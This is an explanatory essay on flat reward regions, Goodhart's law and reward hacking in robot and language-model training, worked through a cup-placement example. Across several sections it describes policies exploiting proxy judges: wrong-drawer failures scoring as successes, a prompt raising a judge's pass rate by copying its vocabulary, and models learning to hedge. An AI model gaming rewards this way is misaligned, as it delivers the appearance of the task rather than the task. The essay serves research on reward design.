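The re-rendered reward in the last row is Robometer's score on altered images. After each attempt in simulation, a program moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position and redraws the frames, which Robometer then scores. Attempts that opened only the upper drawer now look as if nothing had opened. Their average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

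Training with this reward raised success in the simulated drawer task by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, similar to the results with the simulator's measurement. In the flagged stacking arrangement, it eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Drawing the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

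Two simpler repairs failed. The first, subtracting Robometer's score for the instruction "open the top drawer", ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. The second cancelled the reward whenever another object moved more than 1 mm. This reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer.

The main experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs for each reward, and only the drawer task was run on a real robot. Re-rendering needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it has not been tested for training on a physical robot. The check also requires people to decide in advance which mistakes to label. The study concerns object identity and does not test whether a flat reward region over a continuous quantity, such as a cup's distance from its mark, has the same effect.

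### A small cost can decide

The starting policy can lose its influence when the objective contains even a small second term. Suppose careful placement takes effort, and the designer charges the robot 0.01 points for every centimetre that the cup is closer than 20 cm:

reward = judge's score − 0.01 × (20 − d).

Within each band, the reward now rises with distance. The best placements are at 5 cm in the top band (reward 0.85), 15 cm in the middle band (0.45) and 20 cm in the outer band (0). The optimum is therefore 5 cm, where the true value is 0.75. Cups spread evenly over the top band would have had an average true value of 0.875.

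Even a reasonable penalty for effort can have this effect. Each centimetre closer to the mark adds 0.05 to the true value, five times the effort penalty. Someone who cared about both would want the cup exactly on the mark, where true value minus the penalty is 0.8, compared with 0.6 at 5 cm. The robot stops at 5 cm because the judge gives no extra reward for moving the cup any closer.

Any cost below 0.05 per centimetre leads to the same optimum, including one of a millionth of a point. With a KL penalty, the cost has to compete with the starting policy, and its size matters relative to λ. If the starting policy's cups are spread evenly over the top band, the best policy's cups in that band are distributed as follows:

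| λ | Density at 5 cm relative to 0 cm | Average distance | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.5 cm | 0.874 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 2.7 cm | 0.865 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 4.0 cm | 0.798 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | 4.9 cm | 0.755 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used setting for language models. A term that looks negligible next to the main reward can therefore almost entirely determine which outcome the optimiser chooses among those with the same main reward.

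Imprecision can protect against this. If the robot's cups scatter around its aim with a standard deviation of 1 cm, aiming at 5 cm would put half of them in the middle band, so the best aim is about 2.6 cm and the average true value is about 0.87. With a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, the best aim is about 4.7 cm and the average true value is about 0.77. As the robot becomes more precise, it can leave the cup further from the mark without risking the top grade.

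An effort penalty can also make worse outcomes earn more reward where the score is nearly flat. In the middle band, the smoother judge's score rises by only 0.002 for each centimetre closer to the mark, while the effort penalty rises by 0.01. A robot whose cups land around 10 cm from the mark would therefore learn to put them near 15 cm, although the reward is still highest at the mark.

Other penalties work the same way. Among movements that get the same grade, an energy penalty favours the one that uses the least energy. A length penalty likewise favours the shortest of several equally graded answers. This is harmless if the tied outcomes are equally good, but a length penalty may also remove explanations that readers need and the judge does not grade. The next section covers Goodhart's law and more general theorems about attributes that a proxy omits.

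Time penalties are common in robotics. A discount factor, for example, makes later rewards count for less. Liang and colleagues' method for training a robot with Robometer subtracts 1 point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this rule to 4,464 drawer attempts from their smaller experiments. It detected "success" in 89% of wrong-drawer failures, on average at step 236 of 300, but in only 73% of real successes, on average at step 295.

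Wrong-drawer failures were therefore faster than successes and also tended to score higher. Adding a time penalty to Robometer's final score lowered the AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures from 0.195 to 0.125. The penalty made less difference in full training, where wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1 percentage points, about as much as with the final score alone.

### When no penalty or cost breaks the tie

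Some developers train language models without a KL penalty. If a checker then gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, the training objective is equally high for a policy that always gives the same correct answer and a policy that gives many different correct answers. The training algorithm can still favour one of these policies.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse plain policy gradient with a separate adjustable number for each outcome. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and its reward is aᵢ above the current average, then

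rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

For two outcomes with the same reward, this is a × (pᵢ − pⱼ). As long as some other outcomes score lower, a is positive, so the more likely outcome increases its lead.

The robot starts by placing 15% of its cups at 4 cm and 5% at 2 cm, and we treat everything else as a single outcome, failure, that scores 0. Solving the equations shows that the ratio of 4 cm to 2 cm placements rises from 3 to about 12 when failures fall to 10%, and to about 38 when they fall to 1%. The robot learns to put nearly all its cups at 4 cm, although the judge gives both distances the same score. Sinha and colleagues call this kind of collapse inevitable, but their result is for an objective without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the ratio at 3.

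Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find instead that GRPO leaves the ratio between the probabilities of correct answers unchanged on average. The results differ because the two papers model how a reward becomes an update differently. In Sinha and colleagues' equations, a more likely outcome gets a larger update, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a geometry that corrects for this, as natural policy gradient does. Language models share parameters between answers, so neither paper's equations describe them exactly.

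Even if the ratio stays the same on average, it will change in any particular run, because each update uses a limited sample that may by chance contain more of one correct answer than another. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that these fluctuations follow the equation biologists use for genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a population without any advantage. Under pure drift, an outcome's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so the cup at 2 cm, with a quarter of the top-scoring placements, would take over in one run in four. Larger batches slow the drift.

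*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports both effects in a small simulation with three correct answers. When one answer started ahead, GRPO made it dominant. When all three started equal, chance differences in the samples grew until one answer dominated, and which one varied between runs. Rare answers also disappear because they are seldom sampled. An answer with a probability of 1% turns up in only about 8% of groups of eight. The drift stops once every answer in every group is correct, because the answers within each group then have equal scores.

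A weak tie-breaker can influence which of several equally rewarded outcomes an optimiser chooses only if it distinguishes between them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that a KL penalty that depends only on the total probability of wrong answers has no systematic effect on the mix of correct answers. A full KL penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual answers, does have a systematic effect on that mix.

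Random rewards are an extreme case, because they contain no information about which answers are correct. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews reports that training with them nevertheless improved the maths scores of Qwen-Math models. One proposed explanation is clipping, a part of PPO and GRPO that limits how much an update can change an answer's probability. The limit is proportional, so with a typical value of 20%, a probability of 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, but a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. This may favour answers that the model already preferred. Another proposed explanation is that the models had seen the test questions and training reinforced memorised solutions.

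Clipping is probably only part of the explanation. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), some runs without clipping also did well, and the gains were less consistent in other model families. If random rewards mainly strengthen existing behaviours, they would help only models whose behaviours are already good.

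## How does insensitivity relate to Goodhart's law and reward hacking?

People usually associate Goodhart's law with a score that keeps rising after outcomes have started to get worse. In a flat region, where different outcomes get the same score, the score stays level while the true value stalls, drifts or falls, so nothing about the score looks suspicious. The two failures are related, because a judge that never ranks a worse outcome above a better one can still rank policies in the wrong order.

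### Rising scores and level scores

Suppose a camera error makes cups look closer to the mark as they approach the edge of the table. A robot that trains on the resulting score learns to put cups near the edge, and its score rises while the true value falls. Anyone can see this by measuring a few cups with a ruler. By contrast, when the effort penalty described earlier moves the cups out to 5 cm, the true value falls but the three-grade judge's score stays at 1.

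Reward hacking, as defined earlier, requires a rising score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy can also rise while performance stays the same. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. In *CriticHack*'s drawer experiments, the score rose while both successes and mistakes became more common.

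All of these cases at least involve a rise in the score that someone can investigate. A level score is easy to mistake for a sign that training has finished. Wahi warns that a plateau in the proxy does not mean the true reward has plateaued, so a rule that stops training when the score levels off needs separate evidence about the task.

### From tied outcomes to reversed policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J(π) for the average true value of a policy's outcomes and Ĵ(π) for their average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

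J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if raising its score can never lower the true value. This definition allows the true value to fall while the proxy stays level, so a judge that scores everything 0.5 is unhackable for every possible goal, although it is useless for training.

A simplification is an unhackable proxy that gives the same score to some policies of unequal true value, and to all policies of equal true value. It resembles a flat region, but it concerns policies instead of single outcomes. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, and the proxy gives 1 point per room. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, more than any single room, so the proxy never reverses the true order. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, cleaning it alone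 is better than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together. The proxy then reverses the order, because it gives the kitchen 1 point and the other two rooms 2.

The cup judge can fail in the same way, as three simple policies and a mixture of two of them show:

| Policy | Average true value | Average judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: every cup at 2 cm | 0.9 | 1 |
| B: every cup at 6 cm | 0.7 | 0.5 |
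| C: every cup at 14 cm | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D: one cup in ten at 2 cm, the rest at 14 cm | 0.36 | 0.55 |

If the robot can only choose between A, B and C, the judge is a simplification because it ties B with C but reverses no rankings. This remains true if the robot can also choose random mixtures of B and C, since they all score 0.5. But any mixture of A and C scores above B, and its true value is below B's unless at least two thirds of the cups land at 2 cm. Moving from B to D raises the score by 0.05 but nearly halves the true value. This is ordinary reward hacking, even though the judge never ranks a worse individual cup above a better one.

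Whether a proxy can be hacked depends on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains some policy and every small change to its probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either score all policies in the set equally or order them exactly as the true value does. This holds because average rewards are linear in how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the proxy ties B with C, although B is truly better, and scores A above both. Shifting a little probability from B's outcome to C's lowers the true value and leaves the proxy unchanged. A much smaller shift from C's outcome to A's then raises the proxy without making up the loss in true value.

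It doesn't help to consider only policies with nearly the highest reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also contain such neighbourhoods. Non-trivial unhackable proxies generally exist only when the robot chooses from a finite set of policies. Most trained policies can vary their action probabilities continuously, so almost any flat region makes a proxy hackable in this sense.

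That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the reversal is tiny or training would never reach it. If the robot can adjust the probability of each distance separately, moving cups from 6 cm to 14 cm doesn't raise its score. The danger arises when a single action can lead to both good and bad outcomes. Suppose the robot can lower the cup gently, which always leaves it at 6 cm, or slide it, which leaves it at 2 cm one time in ten and otherwise at 14 cm. Training on the judge's score then teaches the robot to slide the cup. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and suggest counting only reversals in which the true values differ by more than a margin.

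### Trading away what the score does not register

Optimising a proxy can also lower true value because improving one thing uses resources that another thing needs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies a world with several attributes that people care about and a proxy that includes only some of them. They assume that people always want more of every attribute, that increasing any attribute uses up a shared resource, and that the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute it includes. They also assume that the optimiser eventually reaches the proxy's maximum, or raises the proxy without limit if it has no maximum.

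Under these assumptions, if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This is because if one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and raise the proxy.

One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a true value of 20. Optimizing a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement gives those two about 7.1 each and the others zero, for a true value of about 14.1.

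Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can meet the first condition, because each further gain in an included attribute is then worth less than the sacrifice it requires.

A flat interval breaks the assumption that the proxy is strictly increasing, but the exchange argument still works inside the interval. Suppose the robot has to place a cup and a spoon, both of which start 20 cm from their marks. It has 20 units of effort, and each unit moves either object 1 cm closer. Each object's value is 1 − d/20, with the cup counting three times as much as the spoon. The proxy always measures the spoon exactly, and only its treatment of the cup varies:

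| How the proxy scores the cup | Cup's distance | Spoon's distance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0 cm | 20 cm | 3 |
| With the three-grade judge | 5 cm | 15 cm | 2.5 |
| Not at all | 20 cm | 0 cm | 1 |

Within the top band, letting the cup slip outwards doesn't lower the score and frees effort for the spoon, so the robot moves the cup out to 5 cm. It stops there because the next millimetre would lower the score by 1.5 points, far more than the extra effort on the spoon could add. The optimiser therefore drives a missing attribute to the bottom of its range, but a partly flat one only to the edge of its flat interval. The width of the interval limits the loss, unless the interval reaches the bottom of the range. If the camera can't see cracks in the cup at all, the number of cracks is in effect a missing attribute.

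This trade requires the proxy to score something else more finely. If the spoon were also inside a flat interval, giving up some of the cup's accuracy would not raise the score, and there would be no reason to move either object.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either keeping the omitted attributes at their starting values or letting people update the proxy as the situation changes. Both remedies are harder to apply to a flat interval than they are in the model. Keeping the cup in place requires a measurement of its position, which the judge lacks, and people can only correct a drift that they notice.

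### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

Whether a flat region falls under Goodhart's law depends on how broadly one reads the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The cup judge fits this definition literally, even though it never gives a worse cup a higher grade. If cups land evenly over the 20 cm, the correlation between grade and true value is 0.92. Once training has brought every cup within 5 cm, the relationship disappears, because every grade is 1 regardless of which cup is closer.

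The regressional effect occurs when selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A flat region produces a limited version of this effect. The cups in the judge's top band have an average true value of 0.875 but a score of 1, so the score overstates their value by 0.125 on average. This average stays the same however many cups are in the top band, whereas with ordinary random noise, choosing from more candidates usually increases the overstatement.

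Extremal effects occur when optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. This category is the best match for a score that levels off near the top, because optimisation concentrates outcomes there. The term also suggests unusual outcomes with surprising properties, but the cups at 0 to 5 cm are ordinary. A plateau in the middle of the range, such as the one from 5 to 15 cm, fits badly because outcomes can already fall inside it before training starts.

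In a causal Goodhart effect, an intervention raises the proxy without raising the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. In a flat region, where different outcomes get the same score, there is no such feature that selection can increase to raise the proxy.

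An adversarial effect requires an agent with different goals. A contractor whose pay depends on the judge's grade and who wants to save effort could leave every cup at exactly 5 cm. The effort penalty produces the same result without an adversary, so the adversarial category describes who exploits the plateau more than how the plateau works.

The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about. If the law covers only regularities that break down under pressure, the top of the cup judge's scale still qualifies, but a plateau that gave no guidance from the start does not, because it was a poor measurement all along.

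### Angles, boundaries and extreme errors

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward rises and then falls. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a many-sided solid, and each reward increases fastest in one direction through it. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction through the interior raises both. At a boundary, the path has to turn and follow the surface, which may lower the true reward. In simulations with randomly chosen rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

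Shifting probability between tied outcomes does not change the proxy. With the cup judge, the path of steepest increase in the proxy ends once all the probability is in the top band, although the true value still varies among policies that put all their probability there. The true value then stops changing instead of falling.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training early, given a limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training stops when the proxy's rise per unit of policy change becomes too small to guarantee that the true reward is also rising. For the cup judge, the angle is about 23° if the 20 cm are divided into many equal steps, so training stops when the slope falls below about 40% of the steepest possible. The rule prevented every drop in the true reward in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending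 on the environment. It would also stop training where the proxy is nearly flat, even if the true reward were still rising.

Extreme errors are a separate problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the true value plus an error. It proves that a KL penalty may give no protection if the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. An outcome whose score is t too high needs a probability of only c/t to add c to the average score. As t grows, the KL divergence caused by this change shrinks towards zero. A policy can therefore get an enormous proxy reward while staying close to the starting policy and being no more useful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly finds that with thick enough tails, score and goal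 are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

A plateau between bounded scores cannot cause this kind of failure. The cup judge's error is never more than 0.25 in either direction, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. This result does not cover a plateau, because the error there is not independent of the true value but falls by exactly as much as the true value rises.

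Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy equals the true value up to 1 but stays at 1 above that. No amount of optimisation can raise the average true value above 1.53 unless something other than the proxy distinguishes between outcomes above 1.

### Selection from many candidates

The true reward can also rise and then fall in best-of-n selection. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that as n grows, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once.

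That statement is too general. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of answers have a true value of 0, the next 49% have 1, the next 0.99% have 0, and the top 0.01% have 1. The average true value is 0.49 for n = 1, 0.92 for n = 8, 0.06 for n = 500 and 0.99 for n = 50,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds when the true value itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. This includes the usual picture, in which a proxy is right at first and misleading at the top.

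Khalaf and colleagues also assume that every answer has a unique score, which rules out ties. Breaking ties at random meets this assumption, because every tied answer then has the same expected true value, the average of its group. The curve for the cup judge rises from 0.5 towards 0.875 and levels off. In one of their experiments, by contrast, the proxy was correct except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true value, so best-of-n selection eventually reduced the true reward. If those answers had been tied, the curve would have approached the group's average instead of the value of its worst members.

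Wahi compares three ways of optimising in an example small enough to calculate exactly. There are five possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B | Flat judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 1 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

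Proxy A overrates rare outputs and proxy B overrates a common one. The flat judge is an addition to Wahi's example. It recognises that a is bad but cannot distinguish the other four. The first optimiser changes the whole distribution under a KL penalty, as an idealised form of training. The second is best-of-n selection with up to 4,096 candidates. The third can only shift probability along one fixed direction by a limited amount, to represent changes to a prompt. The average true value starts at 0.309 and ends as follows:

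| Optimiser | Proxy A | Proxy B | Flat judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the whole distribution | 0.398, after a peak of 0.666 | 0.095 | 0.617 |
| Best-of-n selection | 0.100, after a peak of 0.680 | 0.000 | 0.617 |
| Limited shift | 0.603 | 0.042 | 0.603 |

The flat judge gives the same score to outputs worth 0.9 and 0.1, yet strong optimisation does far less harm with it than with proxy B, and usually less than with proxy A. It also gives equal scores to the outputs that proxy A ranks in the wrong order. But stopping optimisation at the right moment would have given better results with proxy A.

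The result also depends on the starting policy, which, among the tied outputs, mostly produces b and c. If the starting probabilities of b, c, d and e were in reverse order, the first two optimisers would end at 0.256 with the flat judge.

Wahi also gives a limit on how far score and true value can separate. If the proxy's error varies over a range of width M, a policy at KL divergence K from the starting policy can change the average error by at most

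M × √(K/2).

The cup judge's errors run from −0.25 to 0.25, so M is 0.5. With a KL divergence of 0.02, the gap between the average score and the average true value can change by at most 0.05. Narrower flat regions make M smaller, which allows more optimisation for the same risk.

### Scaling laws and the limits of the data

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted scaling laws to overoptimisation. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its preference labels. As optimisation moved a language model further from its starting point, the gold reward first rose roughly with √K, where K is again the KL divergence, and then declined. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

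Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons between pairs of answers, no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

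The first term is the familiar √K. The second appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only with √(log N). The data contain no information about any other answer, so the best estimate for each of those is the average. In this model, a well-calibrated proxy therefore gives the same score to every answer missing from the data, which creates a flat region.

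Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, the limit stops rising, so further optimisation gains nothing. This explains a stall, but the decline in the 2022 experiments requires an additional cause, such as a proxy that overrates answers unlike those in its training data instead of scoring them as average.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better, while curves in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. For the larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the best fit. The 500-fold increase in data in this experiment raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

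The assumption of independent rewards is pessimistic for physical tasks. Comparing cups at 1 cm and 3 cm also suggests how good a cup at 2 cm is, so each comparison can shrink a flat region more than it could if the rewards were independent.

### When a level score is harmless

Giving different outcomes the same score does no harm when the goal does not depend on the difference between them. The walking benchmark's reward stops rising at 1 metre per second. If it kept rising, the robot would have an incentive to run, which would lead to more falls and more wear on its motors.

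A small reward in the wrong place can have a much larger effect than giving two different outcomes the same score. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can collect a very large reward at its real goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. If the proxy also gives a small reward for a useful intermediate step, the agent earns a higher average proxy reward by staying at that step forever. A proxy that gave the intermediate step the same score as an ordinary state would not have this problem.

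A tie among good outcomes can act as a safeguard. Skalse and colleagues compare simplification with quantilization, a method that picks at random from the best few percent of policies instead of taking the highest-scoring one. A proxy that ties all of its top outcomes has a similar effect, because the optimiser gains no score by searching for the one outcome whose score is most inflated. This protection is lost if another term in the objective, such as an effort penalty, breaks the tie.

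Equal scores at the bottom of the range need more caution. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Limiting its reward to a fixed interval stops extreme profits from dominating training, but it also gives a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward. The cup judge has the same fault if its lowest grade covers every worse outcome, because it then gives 0 both to a cup 16 cm from the mark and to a cup in pieces on the floor.

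## When is a coarser reward better than a finer one?

A finer reward helps only if its extra distinctions match real differences in value. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that many of the distinctions made by continuous reward models do not. Most prompts have many equally good answers, but a continuous reward model almost never gives two of them the same score. The scores differ because of features such as style, and training can exploit these differences. Viswanathan and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity and define it as 1 minus specificity, where specificity is the probability that equally good answers score within a margin of each other. To reduce it, they merge nearby scores, deliberately giving some different answers the same score.

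### Perfect ranking with poor specificity

A simple model shows how a reward can rank perfectly and still be oversensitive. Suppose true value comes in whole-number classes u, such as 0 for a bad answer and 1 for a good one. Leaving out a constant, the score is

r = s × u + η,

where s is the gap between neighbouring classes and η is an error that is equally likely to take any value between −s/2 and s/2. If s is 1, bad answers score between −0.5 and 0.5 and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. The ranges don't overlap, so a good answer always outscores a bad one.

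With a margin ε, measured as a fraction of s, Viswanathan and colleagues derive the discriminative ability for neighbouring classes and the specificity:

D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2 and Spec(ε) = ε(2 − ε).

The first formula holds because a good answer beats a bad one by less than ε with probability ε²/2. The second holds because two equally good answers differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)².

| Margin ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two |
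|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.813 |
| 0.67 | 0.778 | 0.889 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 0.595 | 0.99 | 0.793 |

No margin makes both measures perfect, and their highest average is 5/6. A reward that gives 1 to every score above the midpoint between the classes and 0 to the rest achieves 1 on both.

But the threshold has to be in the right place. If it falls in the middle of the good answers' range, half of the good answers get the same grade as the bad ones. Discriminative ability then falls to 0.5, and two good answers get different grades half the time.

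The average is also a questionable measure. At a margin of zero, the continuous reward averages 0.5, even though it ranks every good answer above every bad one. A reward that gives every answer the same score also averages 0.5, and it is useless for training.

Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse errors that follow a bell curve, so that the classes overlap. Merging then lowers discriminative ability. If the classes are two standard deviations apart and ε is 0.5, a midpoint threshold lowers it from 0.76 to 0.71 but raises specificity from 0.52 to 0.73. They prove that the average of the two measures always improves for margins below 1. Whether merging is worthwhile depends on which mistake matters more in the task.

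### Where the variance comes from

Razin and colleagues' result that low reward variance slows training seems to favour continuous scores. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance between answers of unequal value helps training, but that variance between equally good answers harms it.

Their model allows the two kinds to be separated. With s = 1, the harmful variance is always 1/12, or about 0.083. The useful variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of good answers:

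| Share of good answers | Useful variance | Harmful variance | Harmful share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.083 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.083 | 48% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.083 | 89% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.083 | 100% |

A continuous score therefore becomes less reliable as the policy improves. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, so its updates stay as large even when the remaining differences between scores are only error. With the midpoint threshold, the answers in a good group all get the same score and produce no update.

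In this model the highest-scoring answer is always a good one, so a policy that could find it for every prompt would always answer well. But training raises the average score, and an irrelevant feature can be easier to learn than the task. Suppose hedging adds 0.4 to the continuous score of every answer and reduces the share of good answers from 80% to 70%. The average continuous score rises by 0.3, but the average score under the midpoint threshold falls by 0.1, provided the errors stay within their range.

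Viswanathan and colleagues created this situation by training reward models on pairs of answers. In most pairs, the answers differed in whether they followed the instructions. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used more words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A language model trained on the 20% reward learned to follow instructions at first, but then hedged more and more and followed them less well. Performance also fell with the 10% reward, though less obviously. Merging the scores reduced the hedging and preserved performance. Clipping, which limits extreme scores, worked well with the 10% reward but failed badly with the 20% one.

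### Merging scores with dropout

In practice nobody knows where the classes begin and end. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of answers:

- The reward model scores each answer four times, with a random 2% of its internal units switched off each time. This technique is called dropout, and the spread of the four scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
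- For each pair of answers, the method calculates the probability that their true scores are within Δ of each other, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.
- It forms clusters in which every pair has a probability above a cut-off p*.
- Each answer's new reward is the rank of its cluster: 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The reward model Skywork V1 gave two of the Wimbledon answers from the first section, Novak Djokovic and Hsieh Su-wei, scores of −1.3 and −8.2. For this model, Δ was 10 and p* was 0.8. If each score had an uncertainty of 2, the probability would be 0.86 and the answers could share a cluster. With an uncertainty of 3, the probability would be 0.77, which is below p*, so they could not share one.

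Greater uncertainty thus keeps answers apart, which is odd for a method meant to merge scores that the reward model can't reliably separate. This happens because every cut-off in the experiments was above one half. A pair further apart than Δ can never reach such a cut-off, and a closer pair always reaches it if the uncertainty is small enough. Dropout can therefore only prevent pairs closer than Δ from merging, so Δ mostly determines which pairs merge. This may be why using 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout scores made almost no difference. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* with only 13 handwritten prompts.

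They tested the method on prompts with several correct answers, using a margin of 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, original | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
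| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Merging the scores more crudely, by splitting them at their median, reduced discriminative ability to about 67%. Clustering also looks worse on a stricter measure, the share of prompts for which every correct answer outscores every wrong one. With Skywork V1, that share fell from 99.0% to 74.5%.

The more important test is training. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO and each reward model, using two weights for the KL penalty and three runs per setting. Clustering made training about 15% slower. These are the average scores on MATH, a test of mathematics on which the model scored 47.2 before training:

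| Reward model | Original, weight 0.01 | Clustered, weight 0.01 | Original, weight 0.05 | Clustered, weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Clustering helped most where the original reward had made the model worse. Across this test and two others, Viswanathan and colleagues count 10 of 24 comparisons as improvements of more than one standard deviation and the other 14 as ties.

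Some of the results described as level differ by a lot. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average fell by 18 points because in one clustered run the model began answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The standard deviation between runs was 28 points, so the fall did not count as significant. The same failure occurred with some of the original rewards. The evidence supports clustering for rewards that are known to mislead, but it is weaker for good ones. All of it comes from one language model and one training method.

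### When true value is continuous

The argument for merging depends on some pairs of answers being equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that true value comes in a limited number of classes, partly because people can't perceive differences below a certain size. They acknowledge that if value is continuous, exact ties have probability zero and accuracy is the same as discriminative ability. There are then no tied pairs on which to measure specificity.

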